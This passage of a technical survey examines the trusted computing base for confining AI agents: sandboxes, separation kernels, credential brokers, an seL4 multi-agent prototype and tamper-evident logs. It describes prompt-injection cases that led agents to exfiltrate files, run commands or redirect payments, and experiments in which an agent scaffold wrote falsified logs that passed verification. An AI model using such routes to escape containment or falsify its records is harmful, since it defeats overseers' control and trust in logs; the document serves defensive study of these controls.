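| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | verified policy engine | host kernel, system-call tracing, overlay filesystem driver, network proxy, inference of actions, Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime | a full host kernel, an unproved inference step, a language runtime |
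| Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues | monitor at the boundary of an unmodified agent | isolation layer, monitor, host | hypervisor, several filesystem layers, a general-purpose web proxy |
| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | mandatory security kernel with three narrow interfaces | remote identity registry, Agent Kernel, three adapters, part of the host kernel, cryptography | language-model classifiers, a remote service |
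| *Agent libOS* | runtime that controls agents through capabilities | runtime managers, host-side setup code, permission issuers, approving operator, resource providers and their policies, accepted modules, Python interpreter, storage, host operating system | database administrators, the graphical interface and its suppliers |
| Trinity, from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* | small, auditable, deterministic control layer | action parser, policy engine, data labeller and flow checker, tool adapters, append-only log | tool adapters; no kernel, runtime or hardware on the list |

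The number of entries is a poor guide to the size of the trusted base. Kairos has the shortest list, but its "isolation layer, monitor and host" includes Cloud Hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, three pieces of software that stage and share files (OverlayFS, FUSE and virtio-fs), the web proxy mitmproxy, and a firewall rule that sends all traffic to the proxy. Hempel and colleagues cite Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to validate, but they assume it is met and give no measurement. *Agent libOS* has the longest list mainly because it includes things that the other designs also need but don't list. Trinity, for example, would have to run on an operating system and hardware, and a fault in either could defeat its policy engine.

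Tether's list is unusually precise about what has and hasn't been proved. The proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and they apply to the real machine only if the inference step correctly translates system calls into those actions. Sistla and colleagues have not proved that it does, but they test it by fuzzing, generating many varied sequences of file operations and checking that the inferred actions lead to the right decision. If the inference step fails to detect that a secret file was copied, the verified checker will still apply its policy correctly, but to an incomplete record of what happened.

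AgentKernel's trusted base is larger than the phrase "three narrow interfaces" might suggest. Zou and colleagues say they do not claim a small base, and they include the logic of all their security services in it. That logic includes a language model that checks incoming text for manipulation and another that judges whether an action fits the user's goal. The only part of the host kernel they list is eBPF, which runs their checks, but they also assume that the rest of the kernel is sound. By the membership test, that assumption puts the whole kernel in the base. They leave the deployer to ensure that agents have no other path to models, tools or storage, so the deployer's configuration is also in the base.

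Alhindi's base shows how much can surround a small kernel, in this case seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Of the 22 compartments in the payments team, only the five that hold agents are explicitly untrusted. The others are the supervisor, five tools, and eleven compartments of device drivers and network software that the generator adds. The prototype runs on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. Alhindi acknowledges that QEMU, not the kernel, controls what the agents can reach on the network. QEMU is therefore trusted for secrecy, even though the declared list omits it. The kernel's proofs also do not cover this build.

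The six lists also concern different properties. Hempel and colleagues declare their trusted base for confinement, meaning that nothing leaves the isolated environment until the monitor releases it. That base excludes their language-model judge, which would have to be included if the claim were that every released action is legitimate. Trinity is meant to ensure that no forbidden action runs, but it does not guarantee that permitted actions are harmless. A buyer would learn very little from comparing these two lists without knowing which property each one covers.

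### Members that designers overlook

Anthropic's account is useful because it reports failures in products people were using. The hypervisors, gVisor (software that stands between a container's programs and the host kernel) and seccomp (a Linux filter on system calls) were all dependable, but a proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed.

Cowork's proxy checked each request against a list of approved destinations, which included Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that hostile instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's files through that API to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy worked as designed, but its specification wrongly assumed that any request to an approved address was safe. Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on such a list as permission to use every function available at that address.

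The repair added another trusted part, a second proxy inside the virtual machine that lets a request through to Anthropic's interface only if it carries the virtual machine's own session token. It has to be there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request made by Cowork from one made by any other customer's program. But this proxy relies on the guest operating system to protect it from the agent, so the guest is now trusted for this part of secrecy.

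Anthropic concludes from this and similar cases that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself. This is plausible because skilled attackers have spent many years trying to break hypervisors and system-call filters, but the evidence comes from one company's products over about two years. Alhindi points to the long record of escapes from ordinary kernels and container runtimes, and cites an argument that tests against known attacks are little evidence of safety against those a more capable model may find. Past reliability is therefore a good reason to review the custom parts first, but a weaker reason to stop reviewing the mature ones.

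Code that runs before the first check is easy to miss. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. Those settings could make it run commands, so a stranger's repository could run commands on the user's machine before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed each one by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading the folder's settings. These flaws violated complete mediation, which must cover start-up too.

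A component that can grant exceptions to a safeguard must be trusted, because a wrong exception removes the protection. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive hostile prompt or a careless click can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox, however strong the sandbox's isolation is. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so no part of it had the authority to make an exception.

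Add-on tools can enter the trusted base with little discussion. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers, which give the agent extra functions, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. Each allowed server runs on the user's machine outside the isolation, so it must be trusted. If a tool is hosted on somebody else's server, its owner can also change it after the firm reviews it, and the review then doesn't cover the version in use.

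Isolation can also disable a component that another property depends on. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of intrusion, but it cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but concedes that these are not the same as live monitoring. A company that relied on its detection software to record what happens on its computers must now rely on Cowork's own logging for activity inside the virtual machine.

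Saved state may also need to be trusted. When resuming a saved session, all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry as a message from the user. Such an entry is just another hostile input for properties that hold however the model behaves. But if the scaffold treats a user's message as permission to act, anything that can write to the session file can give that permission. If the agent can write to the file, the approval property depends on the untrusted model.

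## Making the trusted base smaller by isolation and division

Since the early 1980s, security engineers have used methods like putting the scaffold inside the sandbox. They isolate a part of a system so that its failures cannot spread, or divide it so that only a small piece can do harm.

### Separate machines on one processor

The security kernels of the 1970s often enforced a single secrecy policy on every program on a computer. Under the usual military policy, information could flow from lower classifications to higher ones but not the reverse. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, observed that some ordinary services could not work under this policy. A print spooler has to read files of every classification and delete them after printing, but the policy did not let a highly classified program delete a less classified file. Designers therefore exempted the spooler,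 along with backup programs and parts of the network software. Every exempt program became part of the trusted base, and nobody had a precise account of what to prove about these programs.

Rushby proposed designing the system as if each component had its own computer, with wires only between components that need to communicate. One example was a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. One component handles the computer's side and another handles the network's side. Data passes between them through an encryption unit, but packet headers have to pass unencrypted, so a second wire bypasses the unit. The component on the computer's side is too large to verify, and a fault in it could send private data along the bypass. Rushby therefore put a small program called a censor on that wire to check that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header, and this censor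 is the only security-critical software in the device.

Few organisations want to buy a computer for every component. A separation kernel gives the components the same isolation on one processor. Each component runs in its own compartment as if it had its own machine, and the kernel provides only the communication channels specified in the design. Components like the censor enforce the security policy, so the kernel doesn't have to.

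Such a kernel can be very small. The one Rushby described ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Its designers gave each compartment a fixed area of memory and let each program run until it gave up the processor. They also banned direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor's checks.

Rushby also defined separation mathematically. Suppose there are two compartments, red and black. Let *R*(*s*) be what red can see of the machine's state *s*, and let *B*(*s*) be what black can see. When the kernel carries out an operation *op* for red, two equations must hold:

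- *R*(*op*(*s*)) = *op*ᵣ(*R*(*s*)), where *op*ᵣ is the operation red would have performed on a private machine. Red sees exactly what it would see if it were alone.
- *B*(*op*(*s*)) = *B*(*s*). Black sees no change.

Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. Together they describe complete isolation, but real components need connections. Rushby's solution was to cut those connections on paper. If red and black communicate through a shared memory location X, the analyst gives each of them a separate copy and proves that the altered system isolates them completely, which shows that X was the only connection between them.

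In the firm's protocol, the scaffold resembles the component that is too large to verify, and the egress proxy resembles the censor. Separation removes a component from the trusted base if it can affect the outside world only through a checker, but the kernel, the checkers and the description of the wires remain in the base. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) later proposed a three-layer design with this separation mechanism at the bottom, because kernels that performed every trusted function had become large, complex and unstructured.

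### Splitting off the part that needs the privilege

Separation works on whole components, but one program often combines a sensitive step with a lot of harmless work. A mail program uses the user's signing key only briefly, and most of its work is drawing windows and sorting folders. Because all of its code can reach the key, all of that code and the operating system underneath must be trusted to keep the key secret.

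*Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006) describes three programs that researchers divided to avoid this problem: a client for online purchases, a gateway for a private network and a mail program that signs messages. The sensitive part of each runs on a small kernel with a few services. The rest runs on an ordinary operating system inside a virtual machine, so nobody has to trust that system with the secret. The sensitive parts had tens of thousands of lines of code and ran on about a hundred thousand lines of system software, whereas conventional versions of such programs have a few hundred thousand lines and run on millions. The division slowed the programs by a few percent.

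Where to divide a system depends on the property the trusted part must guarantee. If the signing part holds only the key, the untrusted part can show the user one message and submit another for signature. To prevent this, the signing part also needs its own way to display the message, which makes it larger.

McCune, Parno and colleagues (2008), in *Flicker*, did without even the small kernel. They used an instruction that AMD and Intel had recently added to their processors, and it works in four steps:

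1. Flicker suspends the operating system and saves its state.
2. The processor turns off interrupts and debugging, and stops other devices from accessing the memory that holds the sensitive code. It also sends the code to a security chip, which records a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
3. The sensitive code runs with the machine to itself.
4. Flicker erases the code's secrets and resumes the operating system.

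Flicker adds as few as 250 lines to the code an application must trust, beyond the application's own sensitive code. McCune and colleagues compared this with the Xen hypervisor, which would add almost 50,000 lines, plus a privileged operating system that could add millions more. Flicker protects the sensitive code and its data even if the operating system and start-up firmware are malicious. It does not protect against someone who can tap the connection between processor and memory, and a malicious operating system can always stop the code from running.

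One example in the Flicker paper was a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates. With Flicker, it could use its signing key on a computer that an intruder controlled without the intruder ever learning the key. The firm could protect a key for signing merges in the same way. But the protected code would also have to check the gate's rules before it signed, or an intruder could get it to sign a bad merge. Flicker is less suitable for a gate that must watch an agent continuously, because everything else on the machine stops while the protected code runs.

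### Keeping credentials in a broker

A credential broker applies the same division to passwords and keys. The agent sends the broker a request, such as "publish version 2.3 of the billing library". If the broker allows the request, it uses the key itself and returns only the result. Because the agent never receives the key, bugs in the sandbox's software can't expose it.

The broker has to run outside the agent's reach. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which has access to customers' production systems. After a year of running it in production, they assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong. They also conclude that permanent credentials increase the risk and that an agent is only "one tool call away" from bypassing any control it can reach. They therefore moved control out of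 the model and into the surrounding software.

Alhindi suggests a similar arrangement for GitHub tokens, which often give access to every repository their owner can open. A separate tool would hold the token, and an agent that reads public bug reports would have no way to ask that tool for a private repository.

The broker must still be trusted, and its rules about what to publish matter as much as keeping the key secret. If it publishes whatever the agent sends, the agent can harm the firm's customers without ever seeing the key. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The firm's broker could avoid this by publishing only builds made from the main branch, so that every release has already passed the gate.

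### Replacing a model with a parser

Sometimes engineers can replace a model with an ordinary program. Suppose the firm's bug reports arrived by email from customers. A model that reads a whole email may obey instructions hidden in it, or pass them to other agents. If the team needs only the invoice number, the date and an error code, a program can extract these fields, check that each has the right form and discard the rest.

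The parser is now trusted to keep outsiders' instructions away from the agents. But it is a small deterministic program with a precise job, so engineers can test it thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct, which they can't do for a model. The fields have to be narrow, because a free-text field for comments would let the instructions back in.

A parser cannot do a job that depends on the text itself, such as summarising a customer's complaint. For such jobs, Alhindi recommends limiting the agents that the text can reach. The designer can remove their access to private data or their ability to act, or cut the links that carry the text to them.

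### Sandboxes and what the host must trust

Every agent that runs its own code needs a sandbox, and common sandboxes differ greatly in how much code protects the host, the computer the sandbox runs on.

A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and networks, but the programs still send their system calls directly to the host's kernel, usually Linux. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. One machine runs only part of that code, since much of it is drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have, but the part it runs is still very large.

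gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and handles the agent's system calls itself. gVisor's documentation says that the Sentry never passes these calls through to the host's kernel, although it makes a limited set of calls of its own. An informal estimate puts it at around 200,000 lines. The developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in kernels. The gVisor project recommends it for coding agents that fix bugs in real repositories, which is the firm's situation.

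In a virtual machine, the agent's system calls go to the guest's kernel. The host then depends on the program that runs the virtual machine and imitates its devices. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* gives a size of more than 1.4 million lines for QEMU, a widely used program of this kind. Amazon's Firecracker has 50,000 lines of Rust. According to Amazon Web Services (2020), its engineers started from an existing program, crosvm, and removed more than half of the code. They left out features that short-lived cloud machines don't need, such as a BIOS. Engineers call the result a microVM.

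A microkernel design shrinks the host's kernel itself by keeping only the functions that need the processor's full privileges and running drivers, file systems and network software as separate programs. Heiser gives the seL4 microkernel's current size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

| Sandbox | Main code between the agent and the host | Approximate size | What else the host's safety depends on |
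|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Linux kernel | tens of millions of lines in full | the software that sets up containers |
| gVisor | Sentry | 200,000 lines | Linux kernel, through a limited set of calls |
| Ordinary virtual machine | QEMU | 1.4 million lines | Linux kernel, including its support for virtual machines |
| MicroVM | Firecracker | 50,000 lines | Linux kernel, including its support for virtual machines |
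| Compartment on a microkernel | seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 lines | the drivers and services that the property needs |

Different people made these counts, so they support only rough comparisons. They also measure two different things, the trusted base and the attack surface, which is the part of the host that a hostile agent can reach. By the membership test, Linux stays in the trusted base whether the sandbox uses gVisor, QEMU or Firecracker, because a faulty host kernel could let an agent escape from any of them. gVisor and Firecracker reduce the attack surface.

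A smaller attack surface is still valuable. If a rarely used Linux system call has a bug, an agent in a container may be able to exploit it directly. Under gVisor, the agent would first have to take over the Sentry, and the limits on the Sentry's own calls might still prevent the agent from reaching the bug. The bug is then dangerous only if something else also fails, so it belongs to a cut set with at least two members. gVisor's *Security Model* likewise describes gVisor's purpose as additional defence against the exploitation of kernel bugs.

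Only the microkernel, seL4, removes Linux from the trusted base. Coding agents usually need Linux for their compilers and test tools, but it can run in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Heiser explains that each virtual machine on seL4 has its own supporting program, which doesn't need to be trusted to keep the machines isolated because it cannot break that isolation.

Drivers can also be made smaller. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has a 569-line driver for one Ethernet controller, compared with 4,775 lines in Linux. If a device has no small driver, LionsOS can run the Linux driver in a separate virtual machine, where the driver's faults cannot compromise the rest of the system.

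Reducing the attack surface has become more urgent as models have improved at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a warning that off-the-shelf virtual machines have too large an attack surface to contain agents skilled at hacking.

### How many Linux flaws a smaller kernel would have removed

Engineers believed for decades that smaller kernels were safer, but had little data on how much safer. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical in late 2017, to determine what each would have done in a microkernel-based operating system with the same functions.

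They judged the harm to an imaginary program that does security-critical work and needs a network connection, stored files and a display. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, which left 112:

| Effect of the flaw on a microkernel system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the program | 33 | 29% |
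| No effect if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Can only stop one service from working | 19 | 17% |
| Can expose or alter data in a service the program uses | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as before | 5 | 4% |

A microkernel alone would have removed 29% of the flaws, and a verified one 40%. About 96% would no longer have been critical. A typical flaw in the first row was in a wireless device driver. Linux runs that driver inside the kernel, so a bug in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. On a microkernel, the driver would be a separate program with access to little besides its own device. The five flaws that would have stayed critical included one that let an attacker rewrite a phone's start-up firmware, which runs before any kernel.

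Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. The results also call for caution because Heiser is one of seL4's creators and the classifications required judgement. The operating system was hypothetical, and the study assumed that the program was designed to depend on each service as little as possible, for example by encrypting its files. The study also shows only where Linux's known flaws would end up. A new system would have its own bugs, although most would be in separate services with limited powers.

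A flaw that is no longer critical can still be serious. The largest group of flaws, at 38%, exposes or alters data in a service the program uses. If that service is the network software that carries the firm's source code, the code could still leak. This is why Alhindi's list of trusted parts includes device drivers even though the kernel is small.

### A team of agents on seL4

Alhindi's payments team combines several of these techniques. A coordinator talks to the user and divides the work. An email agent reads messages from suppliers, an invoice agent compares the invoices with the firm's records, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. Their tools are an inbox, the records, a calculator, a ledger that logs who did what, and a bank.

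Every agent and every tool runs in its own protection domain, seL4's name for a compartment with its own memory and capabilities. An agent starts with no access, and each capability to call a tool lets it use one particular channel. The bank has a separate channel for each of its four functions. The approval agent can call only the function that approves payments, and the payment agent cannot call that function, so neither can complete a payment alone.

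The kernel identifies each caller to the tools by a badge, a number that the system fixes when it creates the capability for a channel. The kernel delivers the badge with every call, and the caller cannot change it. The bank looks up the badge in a table made before the system started and ignores any name in the request.

Agents cannot use these channels to give each other work, because a call blocks the caller until it gets an answer, and an agent may take minutes to answer. Two agents that are allowed to work together share a pair of memory regions instead. Each agent can write to one region and only read the other, so the region identifies which agent wrote the data. If an agent tries to write where it lacks permission, the kernel reports the fault to the supervisor, which leaves that agent stopped.

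Processor time is also a capability. Each agent has its own budget, and a tool call uses the caller's budget. An agent that floods the bank with requests therefore uses up only its own time.

#### Checking the whole team before it starts

A program can analyse the team's fixed channels and shared memory before the system starts. Alhindi's check uses the Rule of Two, a guideline Meta published in 2025. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, reach private data, and change something or send data out.

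Applied to single agents, the rule can miss dangerous combinations. An agent that reads private records and makes payments obeys it, but may receive text from another agent that reads strangers' email. Alhindi's program therefore checks the team as a whole:

1. It lists *F*(*a*), the functions that each agent *a* can call. People have labelled these functions U if they return untrusted input, P if they return private data, and C if they change something or send it out.
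2. It draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever text can pass between them, either through shared memory or through a tool that one writes to and the other reads.
3. It follows the arrows from every agent with a U function to find *R*(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach. It finds *R*(P) for private data in the same way.
4. It reports a violation if any agent *a* is in both *R*(U) and *R*(P), and *F*(*a*) includes a C function.

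All five agents obeyed the rule individually, but the check found violations at four of them. Text from an email could reach the invoice agent and then the coordinator through their work links. It could also reach the approval and payment agents through the invoice agent's notes in the ledger.

The arrows are reliable because they come from the same files that determine what the kernel allows. The labels are less certain, because if someone forgets to mark a function as untrusted input, a real path will be hidden. The check also shows only which paths are possible, not how likely they are.

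Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an extractor, a small parser that contains no model and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The revised team passed the check. This result depends on the extractor working, because the program treats its output as clean.

To test the prediction, Alhindi ran each team 40 times on a mailbox that included one hostile email. In the original team, the hostile text reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and the coordinator changed a supplier's bank account in 7. In the team with the extractor, none of the text reached any agent and no account changed. If both teams were equally vulnerable, a seven-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Forty clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The stronger evidence is that the extractor leaves the text no path to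 the agents, although this has also been tested with only one email.

#### Limiting what each agent can call

Alhindi also ran agents on two parts of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 249 attack cases and 37 ordinary tasks, and repeated everything three times. The agent had a channel for every function in one arrangement and only for the functions its task needed in the other. The model saw the same list of functions in both, so only the kernel's limits differed.

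| Channels the agent holds | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done under attack | Tasks done without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every function | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| Only the functions the task needs | 7% | 43% | 58% |

Attacks succeeded 52% of the time without seL4, so moving the agent onto seL4 made little difference until Alhindi limited its channels. With the limits in place, the model attempted 2,095 forbidden calls during the attacks, and the kernel refused them all. Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant, but with only 37 ordinary tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop, and one from 68% to 58% would matter to a firm.

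The 7% depends partly on the model's behaviour, since a manipulated model doesn't always make every call an attack needs. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that did everything it could to make the attack succeed. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With the limited channels, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 (73%), and the other 27% got through. The 27% figure is more relevant for a control protocol, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

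Every attack that got through used only functions the task needed. In about half of the successful attacks on the model, the agent used its legitimate payment function to pay the wrong person, which no capability check can detect. Alhindi suggests adding rules about recipients and other details in a separate trusted compartment that no agent can bypass, which would be a policy gate.

The experiment has other limits. Alhindi took each task's permitted functions from the benchmark's own solutions, which is a best case. A firm that sets permissions before it knows the task would probably allow more. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and other models may follow instructions in hostile text more or less often. seL4's proofs also do not cover the prototype. It ran on an emulated computer, so Alhindi did not measure its speed.

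The check before start-up works only for teams with a fixed structure. If agents could create other agents while running, seL4 could still control their capabilities, but the analysis would have to follow every change. A coding agent that starts helpers as it needs them doesn't fit the current design.

Another obstacle is that most agent frameworks need Linux, so Alhindi wrote the agents' loop in MicroPython, a compact version of Python, and the tools in C. Running a framework in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, with each tool still in its own compartment, would make adoption easier but weaken some of the guarantees. Developers would also have to learn to work with capabilities, and Alhindi cites studies in which developers understood the idea but struggled to use it in working code.

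## Logs that can be checked instead of trusted

In the firm's original arrangement, the log's storage has to be trusted because it could lose or alter entries. Moving the log to another machine would not change that, since that machine would then hold the only record. With cryptography, other people can check whether entries have been lost or altered, so they don't have to trust the storage.

### A hash chain

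The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, written H here. It turns any amount of data into a short value called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Suppose the leap-year fix left four entries in the firm's log:

- e₁: the proxy fetched a date library
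- e₂: the agent proposed a merge
- e₃: the monitor gave the change a low score
- e₄: the gate merged the change

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end:

C₁ = H(e₁), C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ e₂), C₃ = H(C₂ ‖ e₃), C₄ = H(C₃ ‖ e₄)

C₄ therefore depends on all four entries. If somebody later edits the monitor's score in e₃, C₃ changes and so does C₄. An auditor who kept a copy of C₄ can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy.

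Without that copy, an intruder who controls the whole log can edit e₃ and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will show no fault. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps a hash chain of decisions about agents' tool calls, can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere.

Hash chains are also slow to check, because a proof about one entry has to include everything that came after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that the proof for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events would be about 800 megabytes.

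### A Merkle tree and its two proofs

A Merkle tree makes the proofs much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs. For the same four entries, it takes three steps:

1. Hash each entry to make a leaf: L₁ = H(0 ‖ e₁), and likewise L₂, L₃ and L₄.
2. Hash the leaves in pairs: P = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂) and Q = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄).
3. Hash the two results to get the root: R = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q).

The 0 and 1 at the front stop anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as an entry. The log server signs the root together with the number of entries, and the result is called a checkpoint.

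An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log with a given root. For e₃, it consists of L₄ and P. An auditor who has e₃ and R computes L₃ from the entry, combines it with L₄ to get Q, combines P with Q to get a root, and compares that with R. If the server had altered e₃, it would have to break the hash function to find other hashes that still led to R.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries. The third leaf had no partner then, so the root was R₃ = H(1 ‖ P ‖ L₃). After the merge, the server sends P, L₃ and L₄. The auditor recomputes R₃ from P and L₃, then R from all three. If both match, the first three entries are unchanged and e₄ came after them.

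Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, has 30 levels, so the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification these definitions come from, gives an upper bound of 31 hashes for a consistency proof in the 2³⁰-entry log.

Crosby and Wallach built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events from real computers. A proof for a random event took about 3 kilobytes instead of 800 megabytes. The proofs were larger than the minimum, partly because they also covered the path to the newest entry. One processor core handled 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if the signing was done elsewhere.

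They assumed nothing about the honesty of the log server and trusted the programs that submit events only at the time of submission. They needed at least one honest auditor, because whoever controls the server can tamper with the events a checkpoint covers if they know nobody will check it. The server can still destroy the log. The auditor would notice, but the entries would be lost unless somebody had a copy. So the firm's storage doesn't have to be in the trusted base for changes to the record to be detected, but preserving the record also requires backups.

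### Certificate Transparency

The best-known logs of this kind hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how the attack led to Certificate Transparency, in which several independent organisations run public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it has signed timestamps from at least two logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

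Anyone can ask these logs for proof that old entries are unchanged, so nobody has to take that on trust. But a dishonest server can keep two versions of its log and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. For example, the firm's log server could show the gate a log that contains a forged approval and show the auditor one that doesn't. Each version would have its own root and valid proofs, so the gate and the auditor could detect the split only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party until they can make that comparison.

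### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that makes the comparison for everyone. It stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the log server presents a new checkpoint, the witness requires a consistency proof and adds its signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, lets readers require cosignatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they rely on an inclusion proof.

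The minimum number of cosignatures determines how many witnesses would have to cheat to create a split view. If there are n witnesses and every reader requires k cosignatures, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions, so a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses and a minimum of three, one dishonest witness is enough. A minimum of four would require three dishonest witnesses, but readers would have to reject new checkpoints whenever two witnesses were offline.

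This calculation assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, a signature log, pointed out that if two readers trust entirely different witnesses, the server can show each set of witnesses a different version of the log and nobody will notice. The firm's gate and its auditor should therefore use the same list.

Witnesses also need to be independent of each other. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by separate custodians. The devices all come from one team, TrustFabric, so a flaw in their common design could affect all 15. That would be a shared cause of failure, like the blind spot common to the monitor and the reviewer. The team says the network needs more independent operators.

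Witnesses check that no one has changed earlier entries, but not what the entries mean, so the log's signing key must also be trusted. A thief with the key and access to the server could add a false approval to the end of the log, and honest witnesses would cosign it.

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) run the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor logs the agent's network and file operations and anchors the log in an outside ledger. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor, changes to the anchored entries are detectable, but nobody can rely on entries written after the takeover. The ledger must still be trusted to keep what it receives.

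### What no log can prove

Even a log with perfect proofs and honest witnesses may be missing an event, because the proofs cover only what somebody submitted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another hash-based design for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better cryptography cannot reveal actions that an agent leaves out of a log it writes itself. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs them. In a second case, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out. The log is identical in both cases, including every signature and checkpoint. Any method that checks only this log must give the same verdict both times, so it can never correctly conclude that every email had permission.

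In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on aider, a real coding agent. They gave its scaffold a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification every time. Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, rejects some replies that contain several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection, which affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model.

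Both papers recommend a second record that the agent's own software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the traffic between scaffold and model and compared it with the scaffold's record in both directions. On one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The firm's proxy log could serve as a second record, since the proxy handles every network request that the scaffold should log. If the firm compares the two logs, the scaffold and the proxy are only jointly trusted to record network requests, because a request goes unnoticed only when both omit it. Actions that pass through neither would still go unrecorded.

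So the code that creates log entries must still be trusted to record every event and to record it accurately. If the gate merges change 42 but writes "merged change 41", the log will preserve the mistake. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to make automatic logging possible from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Zhao and colleagues note that the law does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

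A correct and complete log is still useless if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare helps run such logs and sells a service that monitors them, but it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from outsiders. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, there were too many routine certificates for staff to review by hand, and Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its domains. It has no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes how Cloudflare has since changed its service to filter out routine certificates.

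### A Merkle log for agents

PunkGo, the system from *Right to History*, applies these ideas to agents on a personal computer. Agents report their actions to a small program called the kernel, which checks each action against the agent's permissions and budget, then adds it to a Merkle tree. Recording an action typically takes about a millisecond, and an inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries is 448 bytes.

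The paper assumes that the kernel's code is correct, the hardware works, nobody can find collisions in SHA-256, and the agent may do anything. The arguments for the system's properties are proof sketches that no computer has checked. The design also does not defend against an attacker with full administrative access to the computer, who could edit the database and rebuild the tree. In one test, the developer changed an entry directly in the database, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root. This check works only if somebody kept the original root. The kernel can export signed checkpoints, but on a single machine with one user, nobody else has a copy to compare unless the user publishes them.

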